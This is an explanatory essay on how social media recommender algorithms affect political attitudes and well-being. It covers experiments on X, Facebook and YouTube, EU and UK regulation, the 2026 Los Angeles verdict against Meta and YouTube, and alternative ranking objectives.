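Facebook's experiment could only take the algorithm away from people who had been using it. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so researchers could also study people who started without the algorithm. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

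The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Each column compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Measure | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
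| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first five effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. Among those who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed with the chronological feed.

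People's opinions moved to the right without any change in how they felt about the two parties. Party loyalties may be harder to shift in seven weeks than opinions on current events. The shift in opinions seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between turning the algorithm on and turning it off to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists, and some began to follow those activists. Those who switched to the algorithm were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who didn't. After the switch, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

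Suppose a woman follows 40 accounts, none of them activists. The algorithm shows her posts by ten activists, and she follows them all. If she then returns to the chronological feed, a fifth of the accounts in it belong to activists. An experiment that starts at this point and turns the algorithm off for a random half of such people would find little difference between the groups, because both would still see posts from the activists they had followed.

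This would explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes on Facebook and Instagram. By 2020, the algorithms had been making suggestions to those users for years, so any effect on whom they followed had already happened. Their result fits an algorithm that has no effect on attitudes, but it also fits one whose effect persists after it is turned off. Gauthier and colleagues studied X, so their results don't show which is true of Facebook, where people follow more friends and relatives and see less politics.

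One weakness of this explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves were older and better educated than the rest, and used X more for news. They may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they see, and so react differently to new material. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but they can't rule out that unmeasured ones explain it. The estimates for turning the algorithm on also come from only about 1,200 people, and the data on followed accounts from 556 of them. Randomly assigning new users to one feed or the other from their first day would avoid most of these problems, but only a platform could easily do this.

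### Six months of altered feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension like Piccardi and colleagues' to change feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives. Two of these promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced some political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts that both sides were likely to value. The fifth added news from 95 reliable sources with varied politics.

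Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feeling thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

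Two of the alternative feeds reduced polarization the most. The one that added news reduced it by 0.044 standard deviations, and the one that demoted insults and promoted kinder posts reduced it by 0.042. But people who got the extra news also reported experiences on social media that were 0.068 standard deviations worse, so a company that judged feeds by user satisfaction would have rejected this one. News is often unpleasant, and the added posts came from sources people hadn't chosen to follow.

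The effect after six months was no larger than Piccardi and colleagues had found after one week. The two studies made different changes, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the benefit keeps growing. A platform that made the same change for everyone might produce a larger effect, for two reasons. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, and so few users took part that politicians and journalists had no reason to change how they wrote.

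### Self-control and well-being

Experiments on well-being have mostly changed how much people use social media, not how it ranks posts. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They wanted to measure habit formation and lack of self-control, which together make up addiction in economic theory. Habit formation means that using something today increases the desire for it later, and a lack of self-control means that people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

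To measure habit formation, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes a day less. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, because otherwise use should have returned to normal at once.

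To measure self-control, they let other participants set optional daily time limits that usually couldn't be overridden on the spot. 78% set limits low enough to restrict their use and kept them to the end of the experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three weeks, which is hard to explain unless they expected to be tempted.

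The 22 minutes understate the long-run effect, because using the apps less today also weakens the habit of using them. Allcott and colleagues modelled both effects and estimated that people with perfect self-control would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. By their estimates, a lack of self-control accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

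This is the best evidence that many people have the conflict between impulse and reflection that Kleinberg and colleagues modelled. But the participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, the pandemic had just begun, and the researchers guided them through setting limits, so a button in an app's settings would probably have less effect.

Using social media less than they do now would make people only slightly happier. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy paper that returns to the experiment, compare its effects on well-being with those of two trials in which people deactivated their accounts:

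| What people did | Change in well-being, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Deactivated Facebook for four weeks | +0.09 |
| Reduced their use for payment | +0.09 |
| Set their own time limits | +0.04, not significant |
| Deactivated Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks | about +0.05 |

In the experiment with payments, most of the improvement was in concentration. The changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. People who overuse the apps may still be better off with them than without them. Allcott and colleagues value the loss from poor self-control at about $20 billion a year across all American users, but cite estimates that a single platform can be worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to those users.

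If leaving Facebook altogether raises well-being by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, changing the ranking will probably do less. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues detected any effect. These averages cover only adults, over a few weeks or months, and most of the trials took place before short-video feeds spread to nearly every platform.

### How much comes from ranking by engagement

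None of this shows how much of people's overuse is due to recommenders. Allcott and colleagues included web browsers among the apps they studied and didn't alter any ranking. People might struggle to put down their phones even with chronological feeds, although Guess and colleagues' participants spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when their feeds were chronological.

The political effects are also hard to trace to the objective. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, posts in X's algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, as expected from ranking by engagement. But the algorithmic feed also had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3%, against 26.7% in the chronological feed), a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%) and a slightly larger share of liberal posts (33.0% against 32.0%). Conservative posts may attract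 more engagement than news reports do, or X may have had rules that favoured conservative posts and penalised news reports.

Elon Musk bought the company more than six months before the experiment and endorsed Trump a year after it. His ownership may have affected the ranking, but it can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners.

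Facebook's emergency measures of 2020 also suggest that what users see depends on the rules a company adds as well as on the engagement it predicts. If the measures caused most of the fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured, they cut untrustworthy outlets' share of news views by up to a quarter within weeks, and Facebook did not have to give up its usual way of ranking.

The stated-preference feed that Milli and colleagues built comes closer to isolating the objective's effect, because it drew on the same tweets as the other two feeds and differed only in how it chose among them. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's feed, so the engagement objective probably accounts for some of the anger in Twitter's feed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) supports this with a controlled experiment in which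 personalised rankings that rewarded engagement led people to consume more extreme material. But the experiment tested personalisation and the engagement reward together, so it doesn't show how much the reward contributes alone.

Piccardi and colleagues' data fit this explanation less well. Political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Optimising for engagement might therefore increase hostility mainly by showing people more politics. However, the researchers could compare only posts that X's algorithm had already selected. A moderate post that was selected must have something else that attracts engagement, so the comparison could hide an advantage that hostile posts have in being selected.

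Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. The ranking that demoted insults and outrage was among those that appeared to increase time on X, so X could probably have shown people fewer hostile posts without reducing the time they spent there, at least on desktop computers.

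## Duties to assess effects on users, and other objectives, 2022 to 2026

Academics ran several of the experiments on attitudes through browser extensions because platforms had no duty to study their effects on users or to let outsiders do so. The European Union created such a duty in 2022 with the Digital Services Act, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 created a narrower one covering effects on children. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user. The European Commission has since asked companies to make their recommendations less dependent on engagement, which leaves open what they should optimise instead.

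### What EU law requires

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube. Five of its articles are particularly relevant to recommenders:

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms explain in plain language the main factors in their recommendations and how users can change them |
| 34 | Very large platforms assess the "systemic risks" of their services |
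| 35 | They take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 38 | They offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |
| 40 | They give data to regulators, and to approved researchers who study these risks |

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires companies to assess the risks from their services every year, and again before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and companies must consider how their recommenders contribute to it. The article therefore covers much of what Covington and colleagues left out of their 2016 evaluation.

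But the law doesn't tell companies which objective to use or how to measure effects. YouTube may rank by watch time if it assesses the risks and takes effective measures against them. Article 27 doesn't require a company to publish the numerical weights in its ranking formula. A recommender can satisfy Article 38 and still favour engagement, for example by showing everyone the most-watched videos. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained in March that YouTube makes its recommender options hard to reach.

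### How YouTube assesses itself

Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) considers 39 possible harms on YouTube. For each, Google estimates how severe and likely the harm would be without precautions, reviews the precautions it takes, and estimates the risk that remains. It rates the remaining risk of "problematic internet use" as elevated, on the grounds that researchers haven't settled what causes overuse.

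In *Measuring Risk II* (2026), Peter Chapman and Matt Steinberg of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, compare this assessment with internal documents from lawsuits in US federal court. They point out that Google lists reminders to take a break or go to bed, which YouTube turns on by default for under-18s, but does not report how many people use them or whether they reduce viewing. In 2025 YouTube staff wrote that they didn't know whether these features worked. YouTube could have found out by withholding the reminders from a random group, so unsettled research is only a partial excuse.

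YouTube had already measured some of the harms. According to a 2019 strategy document, American teenagers watched an average of 88 minutes a day, and 7% of teenagers watched after midnight on school nights. Among people aged 13 to 24, 13% reported regret about their use of YouTube and 30% said it had cut into their sleep. The company could therefore survey viewers about regret and lost sleep, though these figures don't show how much of either the recommender caused.

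In another document, a senior engineer wrote that maximising watch time had meant "essentially ignoring the initial intention" that brought someone to YouTube. The goal of a 2019 plan was to "increase habitual users" by finding the interests that led people to use YouTube often and regularly, and introducing more users to videos about them. People may return out of habit as well as because they found the last visit worthwhile, which makes return visits a less reliable measure of value.

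In 2018 YouTube's researchers also described how recommendations could contribute to an "addiction cycle". They were reviewing other people's studies, so this isn't evidence that they had found such a cycle on YouTube. The documents come from a dispute in which each side chooses what to cite. Chapman and Steinberg also caution that the documents span several years and don't cover all of YouTube's current safety features.

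The law also requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, which the platform pays for. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to recommendations about how Google explains its recommenders and assesses risks. The law covers several Google services, so these recommendations may not concern YouTube. According to KPMG, auditors across platforms gave the most negative opinions on content moderation, especially complaint handling. An auditor can more easily check whether a company answers complaints properly than whether its recommender makes people lose sleep.

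### The Commission and addictive design

The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In October 2024 it asked YouTube which factors its recommender uses and how they might contribute to addictive behaviour and "rabbit holes" (Society for Computers & Law, *European Commission requests for information about recommender systems*, 2024). A year later it asked how YouTube protects minors from harmful material, such as content that promotes eating disorders (European Commission, *Commission scrutinises safeguards for minors*, 2025). Chapman and Steinberg, writing in July 2026, mention only requests for information in YouTube's case.

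The Commission has gone further with TikTok and Meta. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the law, partly because endless scrolling can put people into "autopilot mode". It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. It wants their recommendations to focus less on engagement (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*).

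A second preliminary finding on TikTok, in November 2026, concerns the recommender directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how people who interact with videos about sadness or body image get more of them. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' use of the "not interested" button.

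Suppose, with invented figures, that watching several dieting videos raises the score of similar ones by 60%, and pressing the button then lowers it by 30%. The score ends up at 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 times its original level, so the viewer will probably get more dieting videos than she did at the start, even though she asked for fewer.

The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users say they want. TikTok would then no longer use the behaviour that YouTube's 2016 system was built to predict, but its feed might not become healthier. People like or comment on only a small share of what they see, so TikTok would have much less evidence of their tastes. In 2018 Facebook also gave less weight to passive viewing and more to comments and reshares, and its staff then reported unhealthy side effects on politics and news. TikTok would need to test how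 any replacement affects users' well-being as well as their engagement.

### Ofcom and children's feeds

Since July 2025 the Online Safety Act has required services in Britain to protect under-18s from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, among other things. Companies must also assess how their recommendation algorithms could affect young people, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue, Jurnalul reports. These duties are stricter than the EU's on particular kinds of content, but they wouldn't cover an adult who regrets spending a long evening watching harmless videos.

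In March 2026 Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the act, asked the companies behind six services popular with children for changes, including safer feeds. Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) reports that Meta promised new content settings for teenagers on Facebook. TikTok and YouTube made no significant new commitments on their feeds, which they said were already safe, but YouTube agreed to notify Ofcom when it assesses the risks of a major change. YouTube responded to Ofcom's criticism by saying that it worked with child safety experts and pointing to a timer that lets parents limit scrolling in Shorts, according to MyJoyOnline's *TikTok and YouTube 'not safe enough' for kids, says Ofcom*.

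Ofcom based its criticism partly on a survey from November and December 2025. In the survey, 73% of children aged 11 to 17 recalled encountering harmful content in the previous four weeks, about the same share as before the duties took effect. When asked about one such occasion, 35% said they had been scrolling through their feed, the most common answer. Children who recalled harmful content named TikTok most often, followed by YouTube.

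This is good evidence that the new duties hadn't yet made much difference to what children remember seeing, but weaker evidence about the recommenders. Children spend a lot of time in feeds and on YouTube, so they would encounter much harmful content there even if it were no more common than elsewhere. The most common kind of harmful content was bullying, which a child may also meet in comments or messages. It would be fairer to compare the number of harmful videos per hour of viewing, which the companies have the records to estimate.

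Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has used its legal powers to demand details from Meta, TikTok and YouTube about how they keep harmful content from children. In July 2026 it began investigating TikTok's child safety measures (Tate, 2026). The British government has also announced plans to bar under-16s from YouTube and other major platforms starting in spring 2027, according to Jurnalul. A ban could reduce children's exposure to harmful content without changing how YouTube ranks videos for everyone else.

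### The Los Angeles trial

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case was a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she became addicted to both and that this contributed to her depression, suicidal thoughts and distress about her appearance. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

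In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their services and had failed to warn users adequately. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held YouTube 30% responsible and Meta 70%. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous.

Zuckerberg denied in court that Meta tried to increase the time people spend on its services. "If you make your product better, then people will use it more," he said, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Meta, YouTube responsible for California teen’s addiction to social media*. YouTube gave much the same justification for watch time in 2012. People do use a product more when it improves, but they also use it more when it becomes harder to stop using. The internal YouTube documents that Chapman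 and Steinberg discuss come from the separate federal lawsuits, not this trial.

Meta's lawyers argued that Kaley's mental health problems had other causes. Google's lawyers argued that YouTube is a video service rather than a social network, and that she had used it less as she grew older. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in one person's harm. The verdict doesn't show how many other users have suffered similar harm, or separate the effect of the recommender from that of autoplay and notifications.

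In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a few days later. The outcome could affect more than 1,600 related cases.

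### Ranking by quality and survey answers

The least disruptive alternative is to keep predicting engagement but combine those predictions with other signals, such as a publisher's reputation or a prediction of whether the user would say a post was worth their time. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people using a service, which helps explain why companies adopted it. They also found that companies could retain more users by adding measures of quality and answers to surveys about individual posts.

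In Facebook's two-year test, showing people more clickbait eventually made them less active. The survey-based reward that Christakopoulou and colleagues tested at Google slightly increased satisfied engagement. A company can therefore make some changes of this sort out of self-interest, but self-interest won't lead it to remove something harmful that keeps people coming back.

### Approval across political divides

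Another approach, often called bridging, promotes posts that people with different politics both approve of. X uses it for Community Notes, a feature that lets users write corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. The method is a form of matrix factorization, the technique behind many entries for the Netflix Prize:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

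The last term accounts for approval that comes from shared politics. The helpfulness term accounts for the approval that remains, and X relies mainly on it to decide whether to show a note.

Suppose 90 left-wing and 10 right-wing users rate a note, and 90% of the left-wing users but only 10% of the right-wing users find it helpful. Its overall approval is 82%. A second note has 50 raters from each side, and 70% of each side find it helpful, so its overall approval is lower, at 70%. If both sides are given equal weight, the first note's score drops to 50% and the second's stays at 70%, so the second note scores higher. The real algorithm estimates users' viewpoints from their ratings, so users don't have to state their politics.

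Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that approval from a varied group of users is a useful sign of quality. The effect of ranking by such approval on users' attitudes is less certain. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge by Stray and colleagues, the feed that added posts both political sides were likely to value was not one of the two that reduced polarization most.

Bridging also inherently favours uncontroversial content. It can rank a false celebrity story that both sides enjoy above a true report of discrimination against a minority that only one side likes. Bridging is therefore safer for choosing between posts on the same subject than for deciding which subjects people see.

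### Feeds that users steer in plain language

Language models let people tell a recommender what they want in ordinary words, including distinctions that a button can't express, such as "recipes, but no weight-loss advice". The model can compare this request with a description or transcript of each candidate video and produce a score, which the system combines with its other predictions. YouTube began testing a feed of this kind in late 2025.

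It can also help with self-control. If someone asks at noon for no videos after 11 p.m., the recommender can follow that request at midnight, when her behaviour would suggest that she wants to keep watching. Most participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues chose to restrict their own phone use when they had a similar option. But the request has to outweigh viewing time in the ranking, or it will fail in the same way as TikTok's button.

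Such a feed may attract few users. Cunningham and colleagues report that people rarely touch platforms' existing controls, although the choices of those who use them agree well with measures of quality and with surveys. Default settings will so continue to matter more for most people. With this in mind, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms offer a recommender designed for long-term value to the user and make it the default for minors. It also proposes that platforms disclose the inputs and weights in their ranking systems and the measures they use for long-term value.

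### Objections to changing the objective

A company that stops ranking by engagement may lose some users to competitors that still do. In the 2020 election study, people with chronological feeds spent less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on TikTok and YouTube. This is an argument for rules that apply to every large platform. The argument is weaker for modest changes to ranking, because the alternatives in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed active time by less than half a minute a day and increased it on X.

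The objection that somebody has to decide what is good for people is harder to answer. In 2026 the British government consulted on making public broadcasters such as the BBC easier to find on YouTube and TikTok, particularly during elections and emergencies. Sood (2026) reports in *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* that YouTube warned video makers it might have to promote broadcasters over videos viewers were more likely to watch. A government with this power could later use it to promote channels friendlier to it. But YouTube already makes such decisions when it promotes authoritative news and demotes borderline videos, and ranking by watch time is also a choice about whose interests count. Asking users for their own judgement avoids some of the problem, though it leaves out people who are harmed by what others watch.

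Surveys can also become less informative once they affect the ranking. Video makers could urge fans to give five stars, as many now ask for likes. Surveying viewers at random limits this, since video makers can't know who will get a survey. The company may be a bigger problem, because it chooses the questions. "Did you enjoy this video?" will produce more favourable results than "Do you wish you had stopped watching sooner?", and managers whose pay depends on the results have a reason to prefer the first question.

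In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech limits what governments can require of platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions to promote or remove posts under its own content standards as protected expression. The Court left open whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, which are closer to the system Covington and colleagues described.

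Courts can block even a duty to assess harm. Also in 2024, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a Californian rule that required companies to report on the risk of their services exposing children to harmful content. The court thought the rule probably violated the right to free speech because it made companies give opinions on lawful material and act as censors. A duty to report hours of use, lost sleep and regret wouldn't require judgements about content, so it might be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

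### Long comparisons, repeated surveys and outside access

Better evaluation would make it easier to choose between these alternatives. *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms keep some users out of ranking changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit them to an independent audit. YouTube could, for example, leave a random 1% of adult viewers on its existing ranking for two years while everyone else got a new one. Comparing the two groups would reveal slow changes that a test of one or two weeks misses.

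The company would need to survey both groups before the change and several times afterwards, on topics such as regret, sleep and satisfaction with a whole week of viewing. It should also try to reach people who have stopped using YouTube, since the most dissatisfied may be among them. Surveying the same people repeatedly makes the comparison more precise. Detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations with a single survey takes about 6,300 answers per group. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones removes 49% (0.7²) of the variation, so about 3,200 people per group are enough.

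Measuring a change in regret would take a larger survey. YouTube's 2019 figure for young people was 13%, and an experiment would need about 17,000 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 12%. Collecting that many answers is impractical for most universities but easy for a service with billions of users. The company could also report results separately for teenagers and for the heaviest users, because harm to these groups might not show in an average.

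Even a long comparison of individual viewers would not measure how video makers respond, so YouTube would also need to introduce the change in some countries before others. If early results show that one version harms children, the company should stop the comparison instead of waiting two years for a better estimate.

Outsiders need access to the data because the company has an interest in the result. Verfassungsblog (2023) argues that Article 40 matters for this reason, citing the restrictions that Twitter and Meta had placed on independent research. The Commission's detailed rules for access took effect in October 2025 and mention A/B test results among the data that researchers may request. But researchers can obtain only what a company has recorded, so they can't use Article 40 to learn whether randomly assigned viewers regret their viewing if YouTube never asks them.
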